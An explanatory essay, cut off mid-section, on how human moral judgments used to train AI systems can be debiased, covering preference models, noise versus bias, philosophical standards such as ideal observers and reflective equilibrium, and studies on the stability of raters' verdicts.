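# Removing bias from the moral judgments used to train AI: reflection, reframing and consistency checks

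## What moral labels are and how they train AI systems

A moral label is a person's recorded verdict on a moral question, which developers use to train or test an AI system. Researchers call the people who supply these verdicts raters. Some raters are paid online workers, and some are volunteers on a website. Others posted their verdicts on an internet forum and never learned that researchers later collected them.

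Developers need moral labels because a program can't check moral advice, such as advice to break a promise, the way it can check addition. At some point, people have to judge whether the advice was right. But their verdicts also shift with things that have little to do with the question, such as its wording, the case they read just before, their mood or their political party, and sometimes for no reason anyone can identify. A model that learns from the verdicts learns these shifts too.

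Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many ways to remove bias from such judgments. Raters can answer the same question several times or in several wordings, take longer, imagine themselves as impartial observers, write down their reasons, or discuss the case with others. Analysts can look for contradictions in the answers afterwards and correct them. Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from moral psychology experiments that didn't involve training AI, so it may not apply to AI labeling.

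### From a verdict to a trained model

Someone can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children and would rather not. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how readers disagree about whether refusing is acceptable. One reader says the refusal is wrong because family comes first, while another says it is fine because parents owe more to their children. In the terms used in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 datasets, the story is the scenario and each reader's verdict is a label.

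A label can be a yes-or-no verdict like these, a rating on a scale, or a pairwise comparison, a question asking which of two options is morally better or should be chosen. Chatbot developers rely on pairwise comparisons. A rater might see two draft replies to the person with the brother and pick the better one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, uses these choices. Developers collect many of them and train a second model, the preference model, to predict them. The chatbot then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

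The usual formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two options, and P(A over B) is the chance that a rater picks A. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the chance is 1/1.67, or about 60%. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, used a gap of 0.4 to plan an experiment in which 590 people compared pairs of written answers to moral cases, some by language models and some by people. The researchers wanted enough comparisons to detect a difference if the best system beat the worst about 60% of the time.

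In practice developers work backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that would make those choices most probable. If 60 of 100 raters pick A over B, and there are no other data, the fitted gap is 0.4. With thousands of options, the scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. Because each option gets a single number, no set of scores can represent a loop in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A preference model for a chatbot computes the score from the text of a reply, so it can also score replies that no rater has seen. A handful of verdicts about one brother's tuition can therefore affect what a chatbot tells other users about their own families.

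### The main kinds of data

The best-known collection of moral labels comes from the Moral Machine experiment. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website how a driverless car should act when a fatal accident was unavoidable, and gathered 39.6 million decisions. These decisions are easy to collect and to fit models to, but they come from simple traffic scenes with most of the context removed.

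A larger family of datasets covers everyday conduct. Many of them are built on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. They had a language model rewrite each post to remove the forum's style, and kept only those that no longer looked like forum posts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments. They preserved the split of opinion on each dilemma, whereas many earlier teams kept only the majority's answer.

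Forum verdicts are plentiful and cost little to collect, but Clausen and colleagues warn that they come mostly from young men in North America. They also found that the great majority of the datasets in their survey trace back to three, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, all of which rely mainly on Reddit posts and crowd workers. A quirk in one of those three can therefore recur in many later datasets that look independent. It is also not always clear what the labels stand for. Nine of the 45 datasets come with the name of a moral theory but no explanation of it, and eight more come with no theory.

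In kidney-allocation studies, raters are in a position closer to that of a real institution. A rater reads about two patients who could both receive the same kidney, described by features such as age and drinking habits, and chooses which one gets it. The questions are short and easy to repeat, so they have been useful for studying the raters themselves.

Preference ratings of chatbot answers differ from other moral labels because few are explicitly moral judgments. A rater who prefers one reply about the brother's tuition may like its advice, its tone or its length, but the data record only the choice. Correcting the moral part of such a label therefore requires first identifying it.

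With all four kinds of data, a model that predicted the moral labels perfectly would also reproduce the mistakes in them. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at mathematics. How much this matters for moral labels depends on what kinds of mistake they contain.

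### Noise and bias

Noise is variation in a rater's answers to the same question that has no consistent direction. For example, a rater might choose the younger of two kidney patients on Monday and the older one a week later, with no new information and no tendency to favor younger or older patients over many such pairs. People asked the same kidney question more than once have sometimes changed their answers. Bias is a consistent shift in answers caused by something that should not matter to the question, such as a habit of picking whichever option appears first on the screen. Kilov and colleagues guarded against this habit by reversing the order of each pair for half of their cases, and they dropped two participants who had chosen only the first or only the second option.

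The difference matters because the standard formulas account for noise but not bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general model of choice behind them, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U). Here U is the option's expected value to the chooser, and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. For two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β × U as the score. A noisier rater has a lower β, which brings the scores closer together but doesn't change their order, so the order can still be recovered with enough labels.

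Collecting more labels does not remove a bias. Suppose that two replies, A and B, are equally good, but A always appears first, and appearing first adds 0.4 to a reply's score. About 60% of raters will pick A, and the fitted model will score A 0.4 higher than B. A million more comparisons collected in the same way would make that estimate more precise, but the true difference would still be zero.

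Reversing the order for half the raters solves the problem, but the designers had to suspect an order effect first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two more general remedies and see a problem with each. Developers could build every known bias into the model of the rater, including framing effects, which are differences in verdicts between two descriptions of the same facts, but this would miss any bias psychologists haven't yet discovered. Or they could have the model learn the biases from the choices along with the values. Against this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Even if simpler explanations are preferred, the choices alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues certain goals imperfectly from one who has the opposite goals and reliably acts against them. Someone therefore has to judge, on grounds other than the data, which influences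 on a verdict are legitimate.

Two raters who disagree about the brother's tuition may both be consistent and free of any bias they would disown, but rank family duties differently. Russo and colleagues found that language models, all now well behind the frontier, closely matched human verdicts on dilemmas where people agreed. Where people split about evenly, the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by roughly 30 percentage points, often because a model gave the same answer nearly every time. A cleaning procedure that treated every split as an error would likewise push labels toward a single answer.

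### Human verdicts in 2026

Besides human labels, moral guidance for AI systems now also comes from feedback written by an AI system and from long written specifications of how a model should behave. The argument for AI feedback is mostly that it scales. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as a replacement for human preference labels, which are difficult to collect in sufficient numbers. In a typical set-up from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model receives a complete constitution, a user's request and several candidate replies. It explains in two or three sentences which reply best fits the constitution and ends with the number of that reply. This number has the same form as a human rater's choice and can be used to train the same kind of preference model.

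According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company's Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the results can be used to train later models. In the constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they generally prefer cultivated judgment to strict rules. They say rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can lead to poor outcomes in situations nobody foresaw.

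OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec and evaluates them against it, but concedes that they do not yet fully reflect it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI justifies writing down such guidance by arguing that greater intelligence will not settle ethical trade-offs, because many of them have no single answer everyone can agree on.

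*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers still depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback but disclose little about the process. Even at Anthropic, crowd workers still select preferred answers, according to *Anthropic*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading each answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically. Because providers disclose so little, outsiders cannot tell what share of a given model's moral behavior comes from human labels.

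Human verdicts also enter training when people choose or approve the principles in a specification, and they have the same weaknesses there. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as logically equivalent but suggests may get different levels of agreement. If so, the wording of a survey could shape a constitution and, through it, every ranking that an AI system produces from that constitution, whereas a biased label affects one comparison.

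The new Model Spec also contains a version of the problem that debiasing tries to solve. OpenAI wants its model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, to consequences they had overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For instance, a user might regret an angry email. But the model may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage at length. Anyone who corrects a rater's verdict on the rater's behalf faces the same difficulty.

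### Outcome-based and norm-based verdicts

Much of the psychological evidence on correcting moral verdicts comes from two thought experiments about a runaway trolley, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge above the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

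Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one or a few people would save more. An outcome-based verdict favors the option with the best total result, so it approves both the switch and the push. Researchers often call it utilitarian, after the theory that Clausen and colleagues describe as evaluating actions by how far their consequences maximise happiness or well-being. A norm-based verdict follows a rule, duty or right even when the total result is worse, and is usually called deontological. For example, the norm "Do not kill an innocent person as a means of saving others" rules out the push. These terms describe verdicts rather than motives, since a rater may approve the push out of concern for the five or out of indifference to the one.

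The contrast matters because a debiasing technique can shift moral judgments in one direction. Suppose that raters who take more time approve of the push more often. A utilitarian may conclude that reflection removed an irrelevant squeamishness about physical contact, while a deontologist may conclude that it weakened a correct perception that people are not tools. Both interpretations fit the same change in the labels, so the data cannot show which is right.

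Anyone who wants better moral labels therefore has to choose a standard first, because without one they can't tell whether a change is a correction. The next step is to measure how unstable the verdicts are, since a technique can only remove instability that exists. They can then design the question, including its wordings and orders, and write instructions asking raters to take more time, watch for a known bias or judge from an impartial position. Written reasons, group discussion and AI-written considerations come later because each can introduce new influences while removing old ones. The last steps are to repair any remaining contradictions and test the finished labels against the chosen standard.

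## Choosing the standard that a corrected verdict should meet

Doctors tend to overestimate how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and mammography gives a positive result for 8 of them and for 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 women who test positive, about 8%, have cancer. Doctors who think in percentages often guess much higher. Training them to count patients instead reduces the error, according to *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*, a philosophy paper on whether similar training could improve moral judgment. Psychologists know the medical training works because they can calculate the right answer.

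Nobody can calculate whether it is wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school, so a corrected verdict needs some other standard. Philosophers usually provide one by describing a better judge or a better way of judging, without specifying what the verdicts should be.

### Impartial spectators and ideal observers

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we examine our own conduct by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see it. We learn to do this from the reactions of people around us. But real bystanders may be misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and we want to deserve approval as well as receive it. Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that we therefore imagine a spectator who is better informed and more neutral than the people we meet.

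In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a far more demanding standard, the judgment of an ideal observer. According to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, has no personal interest in the outcome, is free of passion, judges consistently and is otherwise normal. On Firth's theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because the definition would otherwise be circular, since a right act would be one approved by somebody who knows which acts are right.

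Firth's ideal observer would know how long each of two kidney patients would live and what dialysis feels like to each of them, whereas a rater sees a few features on a screen. Critics ask how ordinary people could find out what such an observer would approve of. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, just as we can predict a bat's reactions without having echolocation. Our predictions improve as we learn more about a case and notice our biases, and other people can help because they often see prejudices that we miss. But we can check predictions about a bat by watching it, and nobody can watch an ideal observer, so a labeling project that adopts this standard can't measure how close its verdicts come to meeting it.

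### Correcting people by their own standards

Richard Brandt tied the standard more closely to the individual by asking what a person would want after vividly taking in the relevant facts and thinking clearly. For moral labels, the target would then be the verdict that each rater would give if well informed and clear-headed.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticized such theories mainly as accounts of what is good for a person, but their objections apply here too. Sobel doubted that anyone could know from the inside what many very different lives are like and keep them all in mind well enough to compare them. Rosati worried that so much new knowledge might turn someone into a different person, whose advice the original person would have no reason to follow.

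*Towards Enhancing Moral Agency* applies the idea to moral mistakes. Rachael, who believes in racial equality, is choosing between two job applicants, Katie, who is white, and Shauntel, who is Black. She would have hired Shauntel if she hadn't known their races. Instead, she follows a gut feeling influenced by unconscious bias and hires Katie. This violates Rachael's own morality, so we can call it an error without appealing to anyone else's.

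A person's stated goals are not always enough to identify a mistaken verdict. In another of the paper's cases, Justine wants murderers executed and falsely believes that Iona is a murderer. Sentencing Iona to death fits Justine's goals as she understands them, but it is clearly a mistake. The paper therefore counts a person A's verdict as an error if it frustrates the moral goals that an improved version of A, called A+, would have.

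It is hard to decide which improvements A+ should get. Knowledge of the facts is an easy choice. Calm is a harder one, because strong feelings may be part of what makes people care about right and wrong. Maximum reverence for authority would produce verdicts that many people would find alien. The paper adapts a solution from Rosati and gives A+ only the improvements that A, under ordinary good conditions, would accept as giving a moral judgment more authority.

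A labeling project could try this by asking raters, before they see any cases, when they would trust their own verdicts most. For example, it could ask whether they would rather judge rested or tired, and with or without knowing a patient's religion. The project would then correct only for the influences that each rater rejected. The paper leaves the question of how to measure the goals of A+ to future research.

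### Reflective equilibrium

Another approach starts from the verdicts people already have and tries to make them fit together. Nelson Goodman described it for logic, where we test rules of inference against the inferences we accept, and those inferences against the rules. John Rawls brought the method to ethics and called it reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a rater approves of diverting the trolley, disapproves of pushing the stranger, and believes that we should always save the greater number. She can't keep all three views. She could restrict the principle, perhaps by adding that we may not use a person as a means, or she could keep the principle and accept the push. She then tests the result on further cases and keeps adjusting until her verdicts and principles agree.

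According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the narrow version of the method fits principles to a person's initial verdicts and allows only minor changes to them. The wide version, which Rawls preferred, also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of her verdicts may change. Nobody could complete this process, and Rawls did not assume that everyone would reach the same conclusions. The method is also still quite vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) found almost no earlier attempts to formalize it when they built their own model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

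In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls starts only from verdicts that meet seven conditions, which he calls considered judgments. The judge must face no penalty for the decision and gain nothing personally from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides. The judge must feel certain of the verdict and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. The verdict must also be stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at different times.

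Most moral labels would fail these conditions. Trolley cases and invented kidney patients are hypothetical, and Rawls ruled out hypothetical cases because he wanted judgments on problems people knew from ordinary life. Dilemmas that split raters, like the brother's tuition, would fail the stability condition. A dataset that followed Rawls strictly would contain mainly real, familiar cases on which sensible people already agree, and developers probably need human verdicts least for these.

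Meeting the conditions doesn't make a judgment correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well can still be confident in a gross mistake. Throwing out hesitant verdicts may even make matters worse. A person with far-right commitments may feel some pull toward equality but have little confidence in it, and keeping only confident verdicts would remove the ones most likely to change that person's mind.

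### A proposal for AI

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to estimate an ideal observer's verdicts statistically. They begin with a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, couldn't review the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. They would like to train a model on hundreds of the surgeon's own choices to predict what he would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the prediction differed from his decision, he would have a reason to think again.

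Correcting judgments for ignorance has a precedent in law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Researchers tested this claim the same year, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard it as confirmed. They similarly want to measure how information changes people's choices about who should get a kidney, and then predict what uninformed people would have chosen with that information.

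Choosing the standard requires much more than pairwise comparisons. The team first asks people which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney and, separately, which should not. It edits the answers, shows the edited list to new participants, and sorts the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial. In early surveys, the vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost everyone wanted to count urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependents.

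Participants then choose between patients who differ on these features, or flip a coin if they see no important difference. The researchers would detect ignorance by giving different participants no, some, moderate or much information, and confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have overwhelmed them. Or it may have changed what the feature meant, since having five children might count for less in a patient convicted of child abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations are hard to separate. They also want to know how wording and order affect each choice, so they can predict the verdict of someone who saw both versions.

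Hiding a patient's race stops it from directly influencing who gets a kidney, but a postcode can reveal much of the same information, so the decision can still be biased. Analysts therefore have to keep the data on race to check whether otherwise similar Black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these methods when they proposed them. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, Sinnott-Armstrong said that the computer would certainly make mistakes too, and that the goal was to have fewer of them. The plan also suits kidney allocation better than chatbot training. A short list of features can describe a patient, but nobody has listed everything that should and should not affect a choice between two replies about a brother's tuition.

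### Four tests

A labeling project cannot consult an ideal observer or wait for its raters to reach equilibrium, but it can run simpler tests based on these standards:

1. The verdict survives irrelevant changes, such as reversing the order of two patients on the screen.
2. The rater gives the same verdict weeks or months later.
3. The rater still accepts the verdict after learning more and thinking it over, which is reflective endorsement.
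4. Raters who began with opposed views come to share the verdict.

A wrong verdict can pass any of these tests. Suppose a rater never gives a kidney to a Muslim if anyone else needs it. Analysts can reword the question, reverse the order of the patients and repeat the exercise every month for a year, and his answers will stay the same. A fairer rater, who weighs waiting time against life expectancy and finds some pairs hard, will probably be less consistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated kidney choices over several sessions and found that people were less consistent on pairs with more trade-offs. Swapping the two patients' religions would expose the prejudiced rater's pattern. But if he openly believes that religion should matter, the swap is a relevant change by his standards, so he still passes.

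The second test can also penalize a rater whose answers change because they learned something. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow the earlier verdict, the later one or neither when a person's answers change. They think the answer depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was just tired, and the choices alone may not show which.

Reflective endorsement would catch Rachael's mistake, but not a mistake that a person has learned to accept. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. A poor patient might sincerely say, after much thought, that richer patients should go first. Other people can also influence what we take our values to be. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14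 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their morality, supposedly from an AI. Those told that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favor patients with more years to live. The experiment measured choices, not endorsement, but a participant who believed the assessment might well defend those choices as expressing deeply held values.

Raters who start far apart on most questions can still agree because they share a blind spot. Ben-Moshe discusses societies in which slaveholders consider the interests of "all concerned" but count only other slaveholders. Citizens of such a society, whether rich or poor, devout or secular, might all conclude that slavery is acceptable, especially if nobody consults the slaves.

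A failure on the first test is more informative than a pass on any of the four. If a rater reverses a verdict when only the order of the patients has changed, and agrees that order is irrelevant, at least one verdict is mistaken by the rater's own standards. This holds whichever moral theory is true, although the reversal alone doesn't show which verdict to keep. Failures on the other tests are harder to interpret, because people can change their minds or disagree for good reasons.

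### The circularity problem

Suppose a project leader thinks it is right to push the stranger off the footbridge. She tries five sets of instructions on her raters. Four make no difference, and the fifth raises approval of the push from 30% to 45%. She adopts the fifth as her debiasing technique and reports that people approve of the push more often once they have overcome their biases. This result gives her view little support, because she chose the instructions for their effect on approval. A colleague who opposes the push could choose instructions that lower approval and claim that those remove bias.

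Rawls saw a version of this problem in 1951. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges follow them without being told to. If he had defined a competent judge as someone who follows those principles, his argument would have been circular. So he defined competence by traits that help people find things out in general, such as normal intelligence, knowledge of the facts and willingness to reconsider, along with a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake. For the same reason, he excluded verdicts reached by consciously applying a principle. Raters told to save as many lives as possible will give outcome-based verdicts, but those verdicts are no evidence that saving the most lives is right.

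Good intentions may not be enough to avoid circular reasoning. In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Alican (2017) argues that Rawls's conclusions were more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed.

A project can at least choose its technique before seeing which way it moves the verdicts. The best evidence for choosing one would come from questions with known answers, like the one about mammography. If a technique makes people more accurate on those questions, they have some reason to trust it on moral ones, whatever their view of the footbridge case. The inference is still uncertain, because a technique that helps with arithmetic could also make people less sympathetic. The dispute over whether deliberation brings people closer to moral truth is partly about this inference.

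### Whose values the corrected labels express

Every correction moves a label away from what somebody said, and the designers decide how far and in which direction. Gabriel describes this as applying a corrective lens to people's preferences, and notes that the result no longer rests on observation alone. He adds that a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still have cruel goals. Designers who want to exclude those goals must set further limits, which gives them even more control.

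They also choose which facts to give people and which question to ask. Marshall opposed the death penalty and predicted that informed citizens would agree with him. Someone on either side could make such a prediction come true by choosing whether to tell people about wrongful executions or the victims' families. Chen and Xie (2026) point out in *The Alignment Target Problem* that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike, so asking what a doctor should do may produce different labels from asking what a machine should do.

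Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they are holding people to standards those people already accept. Most of us criticize our opponents for being ignorant, confused or biased, even if we rarely apply the same test to ourselves. The public also supplies the list of features, and the surgeon still makes the decision. Gabriel's own answer is to look for a fair way of choosing principles for AI, one that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if the labels were left uncorrected, the designers would still influence them, because they wrote the questions and chose their order.

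The appeal to people's own standards is convincing for race and wealth, which nearly everyone in the kidney surveys wanted to exclude. It is much weaker for criminal records and dependents, where people disagree about whether the feature is relevant, so removing its influence would mean taking a side. It is also weaker when the corrected verdict rests only on a model's prediction that a rater would change her mind if she knew more. Where possible, the project can give her the information and ask her again, keeping her original label whatever she answers.

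## Repeated questions, and the effects of disgust, mood and fatigue

A project can find out how noisy a rater's verdicts are by asking the same question again a few days later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this as the standard way to check whether raters agree with themselves. The facts stay the same, but the designers change the layout so that the rater is less likely to recognize the question and repeat a remembered answer. If the question is which of two patients should get a kidney, for example, they can swap the patients' positions and list their features in a different order. Swapping the positions also exposes raters who always pick the same side of the screen, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

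### How often raters change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that were repeated in every session. The researchers chose three of the six because they expected almost everyone to agree on them, and the other three because they expected disagreement. In one of the controversial pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while Patient B would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The two also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work.

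The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but many dropped out, and the results cover the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half the questions. The researchers measured instability as the share of a person's answers that differed from that person's usual choice. In the second study, it was 12–14% for the controversial pairs and 1% or less for the uncontroversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Across both studies, the researchers put instability on controversial pairs at around 10–18%.

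Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version and found average instability of 6–20%, depending on the pair. They began with 1,410 people, but only 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. The rest may well have been less careful, so an ordinary pool of raters could be less consistent than these figures suggest.

Verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas change about as often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each case on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later. Nearly half of the ratings changed. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint, from favoring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8%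 to 20% across the six cases and was 10% for the footbridge case. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts around the middle.

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas and to two questionnaires about general moral attitudes were about equally stable. We might have expected answers to the dilemmas to be unusually unstable, because the dilemmas are designed to make moral concerns conflict.

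Raters in AI projects can be much steadier when the question isn't a moral one. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But annotators often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on overall similarity was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They apparently held fairly settled but different views. A project that measured only the disagreement between annotators might have mistaken it for noise.

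Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the instability in the kidney studies. In Boerstler's second study, a confirmation message after each choice let people go back, and they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one controversial pair. To measure how close each choice was, Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the more often the person switched.

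### What extra answers can fix

Suppose that a rater has a settled view on each question, and that each answer independently departs from it with probability e. Two answers to the same question disagree if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e)

If 12% of repeated questions get two different answers, the chance of a slip, e, is about 6.4%. If the project asks each question three times and keeps the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least two of the three are slips. The probability of this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 1.2%. Asking three times therefore triples the cost of a label and removes more than four-fifths of the errors.

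The 12–14% from the kidney study is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, so it is already an estimate of e and should not be put into this formula. If e is 13%, two answers disagree about 23% of the time, and a majority of three is still wrong 4.6% of the time. The 14% from the sacrificial dilemmas is the rate at which two answers disagree, so it corresponds to an e of only about 7.6%. Two papers can therefore report similar percentages even though the raters in one make slips almost twice as often.

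Averages can also hide large differences between people. On one controversial kidney pair, 20 people always chose the same patient, while four chose their usual patient less than 60% of the time. If a quarter of raters have an e of 40% and the rest have an e of 4%, the average is still 13%. But a majority of three is now wrong about 9% of the time, because extra answers help little when a rater chooses almost at random.

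Such a rater may not have a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving could pick a different one each time and still be following a consistent policy. Taking the majority answer would then record a preference that doesn't exist. It would be better to let raters say they see no important difference, or to keep the split in their answers as the label.

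Repeating every question also makes little sense. On the uncontroversial kidney pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time, so a second answer would almost always be a waste of money. Close calls do need repeating, and it matters most that a model gets them right, because they show how a rater weighs one consideration against another. A project could ask everything once, fit a rough model to each rater's answers, and repeat only the questions where the model gives the two options similar scores. Loops in a rater's preferences (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) can also reveal noise without any exact repeats.

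Some tools turn repeated answers into a score for the rater. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with others, and lets the user choose the weight of each. For moral labels, we should be wary of giving much weight to agreement with others, since a consistent rater who holds a minority view would get a lower score. Even self-agreement can mislead if some raters got harder questions.

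Unstable raters are harder for a model to learn from. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's kidney choices and compared stable participants with unstable ones. Stability covered both participants' answers to the repeated pairs and the decision rules the researchers inferred from each session. With a small neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap would remain even with a perfect model, because the test answers are noisy too. If someone picks Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Thursday from the same pair, no single prediction can match both answers.

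Collecting more answers to the same question removes only noise. If the question's wording turns raters against one patient every time, the majority answer will be as biased as the first.

### When a rater has changed their mind

People can change their answers for good reasons, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake. A rater may have talked to a friend on dialysis, or the questions may have made her think. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the same people labeled the same texts before and after a larger annotation project. If they became better at the task in between, low agreement between their earlier and later labels would be a good sign.

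Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes they found were not responses to reasons. They expected people who had changed their minds for a reason to keep the new answer, so they asked everyone a third time and got usable answers from 241 people. Those who had crossed the midpoint between the first and second rounds were more likely to cross it again, with odds about five times as high as for the others. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one case after thinking or talking about it, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the actual changes. People may not remember why they changed their minds, so the self-reports could miss some genuine cases, but they would have to miss many to overturn the conclusion.

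The kidney data are harder to interpret. The half of participants with the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have got tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their earlier answers better represent their considered views. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later answers do. Giving recent answers extra weight, as some training methods do, is therefore risky, because it would capture the views of people who had learned something more accurately but those of people who were tired less accurately.

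Asking a rater the same question a third time often settles which label to keep, even if it doesn't show why her answer changed. Suppose she chooses A, then B, then B again. She may have changed her mind after the first answer, or the first answer may have been a slip, but B is the right label either way. If she returns to A, the second answer was probably a slip. This doesn't work if something other than reflection, such as boredom with the task, caused both later answers.

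For important questions, the project can show the rater her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why. If she says she had overlooked the waiting time, the project should keep the later answer and go back to similar questions she answered earlier, since she may have overlooked it there too. If she has no idea why she switched, her most common answer, or the split between her answers, is a better record of her view than her latest answer. She may invent a reason to avoid looking inconsistent, so it should be easy for her to say that she doesn't know.

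### Disgust

If most changes aren't responses to reasons, they might come from passing feelings. One theory, which *Scents of right and wrong* calls the affect-as-information account, is that people mistake a feeling with an unrelated cause for a reaction to what they are judging. Someone who feels slightly sick from a bad smell may take the feeling as a sign that an action is wrong.

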